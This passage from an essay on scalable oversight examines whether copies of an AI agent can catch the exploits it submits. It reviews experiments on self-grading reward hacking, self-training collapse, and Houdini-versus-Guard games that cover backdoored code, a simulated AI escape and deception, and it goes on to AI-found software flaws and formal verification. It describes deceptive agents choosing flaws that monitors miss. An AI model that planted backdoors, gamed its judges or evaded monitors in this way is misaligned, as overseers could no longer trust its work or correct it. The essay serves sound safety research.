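If shared mistakes are the main weakness of copies, a different model should be a better reviewer. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 116 programming problems. Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 wrote a program, and either a copy of the same model or the other model reviewed it and submitted a final version. The reviewer couldn't run the code. Hidden tests decided whether each version worked.

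| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6%, 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6%, 89.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4%, 91.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4%, 82.8% |

GPT-5.5 fixed almost two-thirds of its own failed programs, which usually means it found the flaw and repaired it. This is strong evidence that copies can catch many ordinary mistakes. The stronger model did somewhat better on the same programs. When Opus 4.7 was the writer, a different reviewer fixed no more failures than a copy did and broke many more working programs. A reviewer's skill seems to have mattered at least as much as its independence, although ten failures are too few to say much. The experiment also didn't test having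 the writer simply try the problem again, so some of the benefit may have come from making a second attempt rather than from reading the first.

In a one-person study, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) measured more directly how well reviewers locate errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each for reviewers to find and list. Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 64 of the 150 errors, while one review by a copy and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. The copies scored higher on code, and GPT-5.4 on tutorials.

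These numbers also test the earlier method, which uses the overlap between two reviews to estimate how many flaws remain. The copy found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. The method therefore estimates a total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102 errors. Together the two reviewers found 85, so the method predicts that about 17 remained, but the true number was 65. Even reviewers from different companies missed many of the same errors.

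The exact counts are uncertain. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors, most of the copy's reviews were in English although the documents were in Korean, and Song couldn't check the copies' records against their original output.

Proofs are a harder test for copies because a judge that accepts a proof certifies the whole argument. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) checked models' judgments against human verdicts on proofs written by models. All but one of the models it compared were less accurate at judging their own proofs than those of other models.

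*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 judged 81% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 92% of those by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini did about equally well on both sets, judging 91% of its own proofs and 89% of o3's correctly. This suggests that o3's proofs weren't much harder to judge in general, so o3 probably had particular trouble detecting its own mistakes.

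### Flaws that an agent chooses

The catch rates in these experiments may not apply to a deceptive agent, because it can choose which flaws to submit. The copy that reviewed Opus 4.7's ten failing programs fixed three of them, but an agent that ran the same review in private could submit one of the other seven.

The trap summaries in the OpenAI experiment come closest here to deliberate deception. But people wrote them to mislead other people, and had no chance to find out what the model tended to overlook.

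These experiments also don't test whether a copy would report an exploit when it had a reason not to. Khullar and colleagues found that a test can mislead developers even when no model is scheming, because monitors that looked reliable on fixed examples from other sources became more lenient when they judged actions they had just taken.

Low scores can be misleading too, because a copy may have an ability that the test failed to draw out. A developer who tested the 14 open-source models without adding "Wait" would have underestimated how many errors they could correct.

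## Experiments that optimize a model against a judge of similar strength

Researchers must give a model an incentive to get past its judge to test whether an overseer catches the flaws an agent would choose. These experiments differ in how much pressure they apply. Some let a model rewrite a text a few times to get a judge's approval. Others train a model for hundreds of steps on its own verdicts, or instruct it to deceive an opponent.

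### An essay writer that grades itself

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one language model act as both author and judge of college application essays. They started with 23 essays written by people. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall score and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay and the judge scored it again, for five rounds. GPT-3.5 played both roles in one set of runs and GPT-4 in another.

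The only pressure on the author came from seeing its scores and trying to raise them. Nobody told it to deceive the judge, and the model's weights never changed. To learn whether the essays were really improving, the researchers hired 23 people who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, and gave them the same grading instructions. Three people graded each version, and no grader saw more than one version of an essay.

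GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores, but GPT-3.5 rated its own rewrites much higher than the graders did. In the last round, the human scores fell while GPT-3.5's stayed high. The graders agreed with GPT-3.5 that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their scores for depth, detail and style stopped rising after one rewrite or eventually fell. Grammar mistakes are easier to confirm than flaws in depth, detail or style.

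The researchers let each role see either one or three earlier rounds of the conversation. When the author and the judge saw the same rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger when both saw three. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The inflation therefore depended more on sharing context than on its length.

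Pan and colleagues also had a fresh copy of GPT-3.5, the same model as the author and the judge, score each essay without seeing the conversation. Its scores stayed close to the human ones. Sharing a model therefore can't fully explain why the author and the judge overrated the same essays, although the researchers suspected it was the cause. A judge that has just asked for more vivid detail may raise its score simply because the author added some. Khullar and colleagues found a similar leniency when models rated work they had produced earlier in the same conversation.

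A fresh start therefore seems to help here too. However, the author never saw the fresh copy's scores, so its essays were not optimized against them. With that optimization, it might have found essays that the fresh copy overrated. The runs in which the two roles saw different rounds are better evidence because the judge guided the author, although five rewrites allow very little search.

GPT-4 inflated its scores less than GPT-3.5 did, and human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds. Two models are too few to show whether the problem keeps shrinking as models improve.

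### Training a model on its own answers

Training applies much more optimization pressure, because it changes the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without giving it any correct answers. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer counted as correct, so in effect 32 copies of the model judged one another's work by vote. Solutions that reached that answer received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0.

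If 12 of the 32 solutions reach the right answer and the other 20 are spread over ten wrong ones, the right answer wins the vote and training makes it more common. But if 14 of the 20 wrong solutions make the same mistake and reach the same wrong answer, that answer wins and becomes more common instead. The method works only while more copies agree on the right answer than on any single wrong one.

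At first, training on votes raised the model's accuracy on competition problems it hadn't trained on about as fast as training on the true answers did. At its peak, accuracy was about twice the original model's. On two of the three training sets, training on votes matched the best results of training on true answers. On the third, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, it reached about 75% of the final performance of training on true answers.

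On that harder collection, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training on true answers kept producing gradual improvements. The same collapse happened on one of the easier sets when the model trained on it for more than two passes. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earns the full reward under the voting rule, because when all 32 solutions to a problem end in the same answer, every solution agrees with the majority.

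An outside observer could easily have detected the collapse. The model's reward jumped just as its accuracy fell, and its outputs suddenly became very different from those of the original model. Anyone who read a few solutions would have noticed that they were nonsense. The vote didn't catch this because the copies didn't read the solutions. Each copy voted only by giving its own answer, and the collapsed copies all gave the same answer.

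In another version of the experiment, Shafayat and colleagues took the model's most common answer to each problem before training and used it as a fixed label throughout. Training remained stable, and accuracy was comparable to that reached with continually updated votes. Giving the same answer to every problem no longer earned a high reward, because that answer would rarely match the fixed labels.

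Current copies of the agent improve as it does, but in this experiment the training they shared with it also made both worse. A frozen copy avoids that danger, but it will fall behind a capable enough agent. Developers could use both kinds of judge, with current copies looking for difficult flaws and an old one checking whether the current copies' standards have shifted.

The researchers found other ways to prevent or delay the collapse. They could stop training at the right time by checking accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers, and 1% of the harder collection was enough. When they trained the model only on the easiest third of that collection, it went through the problems three times without collapsing and did about as well as a model trained on the true answers to all of them. They could identify the easy problems without knowing any answers by choosing those on which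 the model's solutions agreed most often.

These remedies are less useful for the tasks amplified oversight is meant for. Developers may have no trustworthy answers to a question about economic policy, and they need help mainly with hard cases. If the copies share a mistake about a problem, their frequent agreement is also a poor sign that the problem is easy.

The experiment is a limited test of the symmetry argument because nobody asked the copies to look for flaws or rewarded them for finding any. It does show that agreement among copies can start as good evidence and become worthless after a few hundred training steps.

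### Four games between an agent and an overseer

In each of the four games in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a model called Houdini tried to get past oversight and a model called the Guard tried to stop it. The researchers instructed the models to play these roles but didn't train them to do so. They tested 14 models in different combinations, including matches in which the same model played both sides.

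- **Mafia:** Five villagers, who are the Guards, try to identify one secret Mafia member, who is Houdini. The Mafia member eliminates a villager each night, and each day the surviving players discuss their suspicions and vote someone out. The villagers lose if the Mafia member survives until only one villager is left.
- **Debate:** Two models argue for opposite answers to a question. The judge is the Guard and wins by choosing the correct answer.
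- **Backdoor Code:** Houdini changes a working program so that it gives a wrong output on one input of Houdini's choice but still passes a set of tests that Houdini can't see. The Guard reads the program, without its comments, and decides whether it contains a backdoor.
- **Wargames:** Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays the system monitoring it. Each side sends five planned actions per simulated month to a narrator, another language model, which decides what happens. After five months, the narrator says whether the AI escaped.

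The researchers summarized the results with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If the Guard's rating is E_G and Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

In each game, a model has one rating as the Guard and another as Houdini. The Guard has a 50% chance of winning if its rating equals Houdini's, about 64% if its rating is 100 points higher, and about 91% if it is 400 points higher.

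Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, g. As a measure of g they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, rise in a straight line as g increased, and level off once the model could play no better. Between the two flat parts, the curve is

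E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

Here E₁ is the rating of a model that can barely play, g₁ is the general ability at which ratings start to rise, and α is how many points the rating rises for each extra point of general ability.

The first test used a counting game in which two players take turns counting upward by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and the models' ratings had roughly the expected shape. The player who goes first can always win by ending each turn on 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Once the models were capable enough to discover this strategy, further ability didn't help them.

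The counting game also shows why equal ability doesn't guarantee equal success. If two copies both play perfectly, the one that goes first always wins. The rules of an oversight task with a similar structure may favor the agent or the overseer, however capable both become.

### When the agent and the overseer are equally capable

An overseer built from copies has the same general ability as the agent, so we compare the Guard's curve with Houdini's at the same value of g. Suppose the Guard starts 100 points ahead in the game and gains 1 point there for each point of general ability, while Houdini gains 1.5. The Guard wins 64% of matches at first, 50% when both models are 200 points more capable, and 36% when both are 400 points more capable, even though the two always have equal general ability.

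The fitted curves differ greatly between the games:

| Game | How the ratings change with general ability | Guard's success rate against an equally capable Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor Code | Both rise, Houdini's faster | Above 50%, but falling as both improve |
| Debate | The Guard's rises, Houdini's stays flat | At least about 52%, and rising |
| Mafia | Both rise, the Guard's faster | Rising |
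| Wargames | The Guard's rises, Houdini's changes little | Rising |

In three of the four games, the overseer did better against its opponent as both became more capable. Alex Turner, who argued that a grader will not be secure against an actor of similar intelligence, had seen no reason to expect this. But an overseer that recognized every exploit would win every match, and even winning 99% of matches requires a lead of about 800 rating points.

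Backdoor Code most resembles the file-storage example. The researchers started from 225 difficult programming problems. Houdini suggested five backdoors for each problem, chose one and wrote it into the solution, with up to five attempts to produce one that worked. The Guard then judged the program five times, and the majority verdict counted.

ChatGPT-4o wrote one of the most successful backdoors, in a program that calculates how much garbage is left over from one day to the next. The backdoor wrongly set the leftover amount to zero on the second-to-last day, but only when that day's garbage left a remainder of 1. Only three of the models noticed it when acting as Guards.

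The Guard usually did well in this game, and even the strongest Houdinis won at most about half of their matches against the weakest Guards. But the Guard won many matches because Houdini failed to write a working backdoor. For example, a Guard that catches only half of the working backdoors still wins 80% of its matches if Houdini writes a working one 40% of the time. The rules also don't penalize false alarms, so a Guard that called every program malicious would win every match but be useless as an overseer.

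More capable Houdinis won more often because they produced more backdoors that worked, not because the backdoors were harder to detect. Against a given Houdini, more capable Guards did about as well as less capable ones. General ability therefore had a large effect on programming but little effect on deception or detection. The blog post *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* noted that a future model could become better at playing Houdini than Guard if the trend continued. However, much of Houdini's improvement should end once models can almost always write a working backdoor. After that, the Guard's success rate will depend on how many backdoors it detects.

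In Debate, stronger debaters didn't win more often, because a better debater can also make a better case for the correct answer. More capable judges were more accurate on a set of questions that people often get wrong. On another set of questions, neither side's rating changed much with ability. The judge also has an advantage over most overseers because it chooses between only two answers, so it would be right half the time by guessing.

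The villagers in Mafia have a similar advantage. If the game begins at night and everyone votes at random, the Mafia member is voted out about 47% of the time (7 in 15). A 60% success rate would therefore be much less impressive for the villagers than for a reviewer looking for one bad line among 20,000.

The results of Wargames depend partly on what the narrator, Gemini 2.0 Flash, invents. In one match, GPT-4o played both the AI and the monitor, and the AI escaped after winning over a researcher called Anya Sharma, who smuggled it out on a hard drive. The narrator introduced Sharma in 12% of all matches. More capable models playing the AI followed roughly the same strategies as less capable ones, which may be why they didn't escape more often. The GPT-4o match shows a monitor losing to a copy of itself, but only in a story, where nobody had to carry out the plan.

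Engels and colleagues also calculated how often oversight would succeed if the agent were 400 points more capable than the first overseer. That overseer could supervise a slightly stronger model, which could supervise a stronger one still, until the chain reached the agent. With the best number of steps, the success rate would be 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These are extrapolations, since the most and least capable models in the experiments were only 274 points apart.

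The Debate figure also gives the lower limit in the table. A chain succeeds only if every step does, so the first overseer must have at least a 51.7% chance of succeeding against the slightly stronger model it supervises. Its chance against an equally strong model is at least as high, because Houdini's fitted rating never falls as ability rises. The same reasoning gives limits of 9% to 14% for the other games, which are too low to be informative.

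The models in these games all date from early 2025 or earlier and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The slopes may have changed since then, particularly in Backdoor Code, where results depended heavily on models' ability to write working programs.

### How exploits respond to more pressure

Instructing a model to deceive is a crude kind of pressure because nobody can say how strong it is. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a way to adjust the pressure. The researchers trained a language model to give clues in a simplified word game, under overseers with different flaws, and varied how strongly the training encouraged the model to work against the overseer. The model needed a stronger incentive to begin exploiting the flaws when the overseer used scalable oversight techniques than when it used the basic form of oversight.

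In that experiment, better oversight made exploits less attractive without ruling them out. That is enough to deter exploits if honest work is well rewarded, but it falls short of recognizing every exploit. The researchers also replaced the language model with a search that scored N possible clues and took the best. The search exploited the overseer more than the trained model did at a similar level of optimization and incentive. The researchers suspected that it was exploiting random errors in the program that measured how closely words were related. A trained model may therefore miss exploits that a more thorough search would find, so its good behavior doesn't prove that the overseer is robust.

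None of these experiments meets every requirement for a direct test of the symmetry argument. The essay and mathematics experiments used the same model on both sides, but the judges only gave scores or votes and weren't rewarded for finding flaws. In the four games, the two sides had opposing goals, but most matches were between different models, and Houdini couldn't practice against a private copy of the Guard before submitting its work. The researchers also didn't increase the judge's budget step by step to see how many exploits still got through.

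An experiment that varies the number of copies could show whether they miss flaws at random or share blind spots, because adding copies would keep reducing the number of missed backdoors only if the misses were random. Researchers could then train the agent against the larger panel and measure how quickly it learned to produce backdoors that all the copies miss. They could mix in honest programs so that the panel couldn't win by rejecting everything.

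## What software and mathematics show in practice

Outside experiments, mathematicians and programmers already check large numbers of findings by AI systems. Nobody rewarded these systems for fooling their reviewers, but the records show how much work it takes to confirm a reported flaw or certify a whole program.

### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is a long-standing claim about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into a new list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map is invertible, so two different inputs never give the same output.

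In July 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. It turns the numbers x, y and z into u, v and w:

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To check it, you first calculate the determinant from the rates at which u, v and w change with x, y and z. Everything cancels except −2, so the map meets the conjecture's condition. Then you look for two inputs with the same output. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0). For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so:

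- u = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- v = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- w = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The two outputs are the same, so the Jacobian conjecture is false. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does the whole check in a few lines of computer algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a machine-checked version, dated the day the counterexample was announced.

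Finding the map was much harder, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new. The formulas have degree seven, so the determinant could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them have to vanish. A general map of this degree in three variables has only 360 coefficients, 120 for each of its three polynomials. Even with only whole-number coefficients from −12 to 12, the range this map uses, there would be about 10^503 maps to test. Tao considered it highly unlikely that brute force would find one that worked.

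People could confirm the counterexample before anyone had explained it. Tao later explained it in terms of multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A typical cubic polynomial splits into such a pair in three ways, which is why three different inputs to the map share an output. But one step of the construction still has no geometric explanation that satisfies him. *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, 2026) explains which terms appear in the formulas but not why they have those coefficients.

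An overseer can likewise accept a witness without following the agent's reasoning, but such a witness can only refute the conjecture. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions, and no list of maps that satisfy it, however long, would prove it.

### Bugs that come with a demonstration

For a software flaw, the witness is usually a reproducer, a script or file that triggers the flaw on a test machine. Writing one used to be a difficult part of reporting a flaw, but AI tools now often produce good ones with "just a prompt or two", according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other 2026 posts by Daniel Stenberg. He is the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with around thirty billion installations.

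In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher used the company's OSS Scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl in a long time. During an upload, a malicious server could make curl keep using a block of memory after releasing it. The server could fill that block with its own data and, under the right conditions, run its own code on the victim's machine. The report included a complete test setup that triggered the flaw, and curl's security team confirmed it within hours.

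Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the flaws its Claude models find in open-source software. By November 2, the models had flagged 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had tried to reproduce 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real vulnerabilities. An earlier update, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives figures for flaws that the model Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Stenberg reports the outcomes of two batches of AI findings about curl, from Mythos in May and OSS Scanner in November.

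| Findings | Reviewed | Accepted as vulnerabilities | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude findings reviewed by outside firms, to November | 6,376 | 6,009 (94.2%) | 367 |
| Mythos findings rated high or critical, to May | 1,752 | 1,587 (90.6%) | 165 |
| Mythos findings in curl, May | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| OSS Scanner findings in curl, November | 45 | 5 (11.1%) | 40 |

Most of the 40 findings that curl rejected in November described real mistakes, so the first and last rows conflict less than they appear to. The maintainers classed 36 of the 40 as ordinary bugs, which means 41 of all 45 reports, or 91%, described a real mistake. The disagreement was mainly about whether the mistakes could harm anyone. Stenberg describes the problems as theoretical and says no user had run into them, and curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The outside firms' 94.2%, by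 contrast, includes flaws already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

The Mythos figures show a similar difference. Of the reviewed flaws, 90.6% were real, but reviewers agreed that only 62.4% were high or critical in severity.

These records support Christiano's claim that reported flaws are usually easy to confirm, but only for questions that a reproducer can settle. A reproducer can show that a program misbehaves. Whether the misbehavior matters depends on how people use the program, and that can take much longer to decide. In December 2025, the curl team fixed a bug in how the program checks website certificates but judged it too unlikely to cause harm to count as a vulnerability. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which rules on such disputes. The appeal reached curl in February 2026, and MITRE didn't decide in curl's favor until late June.

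### What false alarms cost

A judge also has to spend time on false reports. The curl project used to pay up to $10,000 for a report of a critical flaw, and it received many reports of flaws that an AI had invented. It ended these payments in January 2026 and threatened to ban and publicly ridicule anyone who wasted its time (Tsai 2026, *curl Removes Bug Bounties*).

Stenberg says invented flaws have practically disappeared from vulnerability reports since the spring of 2026, but the reports keep coming. In May, curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post of his that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so they could recover.

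Suppose assessing a report takes two hours. If 94.2% of reports describe real vulnerabilities, maintainers spend just over two hours for each one they confirm. At the 11.1% rate of curl's November batch, they spend 18 hours. One report in that batch recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about.

An amplified overseer would face the same problem, because copies can write reports much faster than a person can assess them. Developers could reduce a copy's reward whenever the judge rejects its report, but this would discourage copies from mentioning suspicions they cannot prove. Other copies could screen the reports first, but the judge would then never see real flaws that they wrongly dismissed.

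Confirming a flaw also doesn't fix it. By November, maintainers had received 5,087 of Claude's findings and, as far as Anthropic knew, had patched 629. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of these without review by an outside firm. In May, some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Outsiders cannot yet check most of these figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding so that people can later check that it hasn't changed the details, but a hash doesn't show that the finding is correct or new. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November, largely because many reported findings were duplicates of other Anthropic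 findings.

### Proofs about every input

Even if maintainers fixed every reported flaw, they wouldn't know how many remained. Formal verification instead proves that, for every permitted input, a program meets its specification, which states exactly what the program must or must not do. A computer checks the proof.

Formal verification used to be too expensive for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

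Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem created specifications from existing fuzz tests, small programs that run a library on many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof covers every input within the stated limits, not only the ones a fuzz test runs.

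According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 fuzz-test programs exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux, not to every machine that runs these libraries.

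The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 33 lines per machine instruction in a typical program, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. If some permitted input crashes a program, no correct proof can show that the program never crashes, so someone has to fix the bug before the proof can succeed.

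The comparison with seL4 isn't quite fair, because the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its designers specified, which is much more than not crashing. But Claude has also written proofs of very difficult results. Mathematicians needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which has 13 million lines, in 11 days in 2026, working largely on its own.

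### A checker that is not a copy

A proof checker can determine whether those millions of lines are valid without anyone reading them. It applies fixed logical rules to every step and rejects any proof that breaks them. The checker is a small program that has itself been verified. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it therefore doesn't matter if the model writing the proof makes things up, because the checker will reject the invalid proof and the model will have to try again.

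The checker shares no weights or training with the agent, so it doesn't have the agent's blind spots. Even if a false step looks right to every copy, the checker rejects it. It also doesn't have to become smarter as the agent does, because the same rules apply to a proof of any length. An agent might still find a bug in the checker. Anthropic reduced this risk for Fermat's Last Theorem by running the proof through a second, independently written checker.

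Writing proofs may also help copies find flaws. According to Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026), engineers at the software company Category Labs reported that leading models often missed bugs in ordinary code review but found them when asked to construct proofs about the code. A proof has to cover every case, so a model writing one can't call a routine safe after only skimming it. If this result is typical, experiments in which models only review code underestimate what copies can find.

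### A correct proof of the wrong property

A proof checker doesn't check whether the specification is the one people needed. Suppose the file-storage program never crashes but has a backdoor triggered by a secret file name. Claude could write a correct proof that the program never crashes, and the checker would accept the proof even though the program is an exploit.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part becomes choosing the specification and the model of the system. A model can leave out or misdescribe something important. When the Ethereum Foundation examined a set of machine-checked proofs about a RISC-V system called SP1, it listed the assumptions they relied on, including that the official RISC-V specification had been translated correctly and that certain lookup tables were correct. If one of these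 assumptions is false, the proofs can pass the checker and still be wrong about the real system.

If copies of the agent write the specification, their blind spots can affect the result. In one test, Claude's specifications were "arguably valid" for 98.8% of problems but also passed a stricter scoring method for only 81.3%, according to ScienceToStartup (2026). Anthropic's library project limited this risk by taking its standard from existing fuzz tests. A specification is also usually far shorter than its proof, so a person is more likely to understand it.

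### Flaws that never enter the records

In Anthropic's tally, 94.2% of the reviewed findings were real. To judge how well copies catch exploits, developers would need to know what share of real flaws the copies find. They cannot calculate that from any tally of reports, because it leaves out the flaws that everyone missed. Some of the bugs Anthropic found in the 123 libraries had gone unnoticed for years. Readers of a list of known flaws compiled before Anthropic found them could not have known that these bugs were missing.

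Most of these flaws were probably also accidents, not flaws that a deceptive agent had picked because its copies missed them.

The tasks are also unusually easy to judge. Anyone can check whether a program crashes or whether two inputs to a map give the same output. A plan to reform a pension system has no agreed specification and no test that reproduces its flaws. Even for curl, where a test could show the program misbehaving, the maintainers disagreed with the AI's assessment of whether most of the reported bugs were dangerous.
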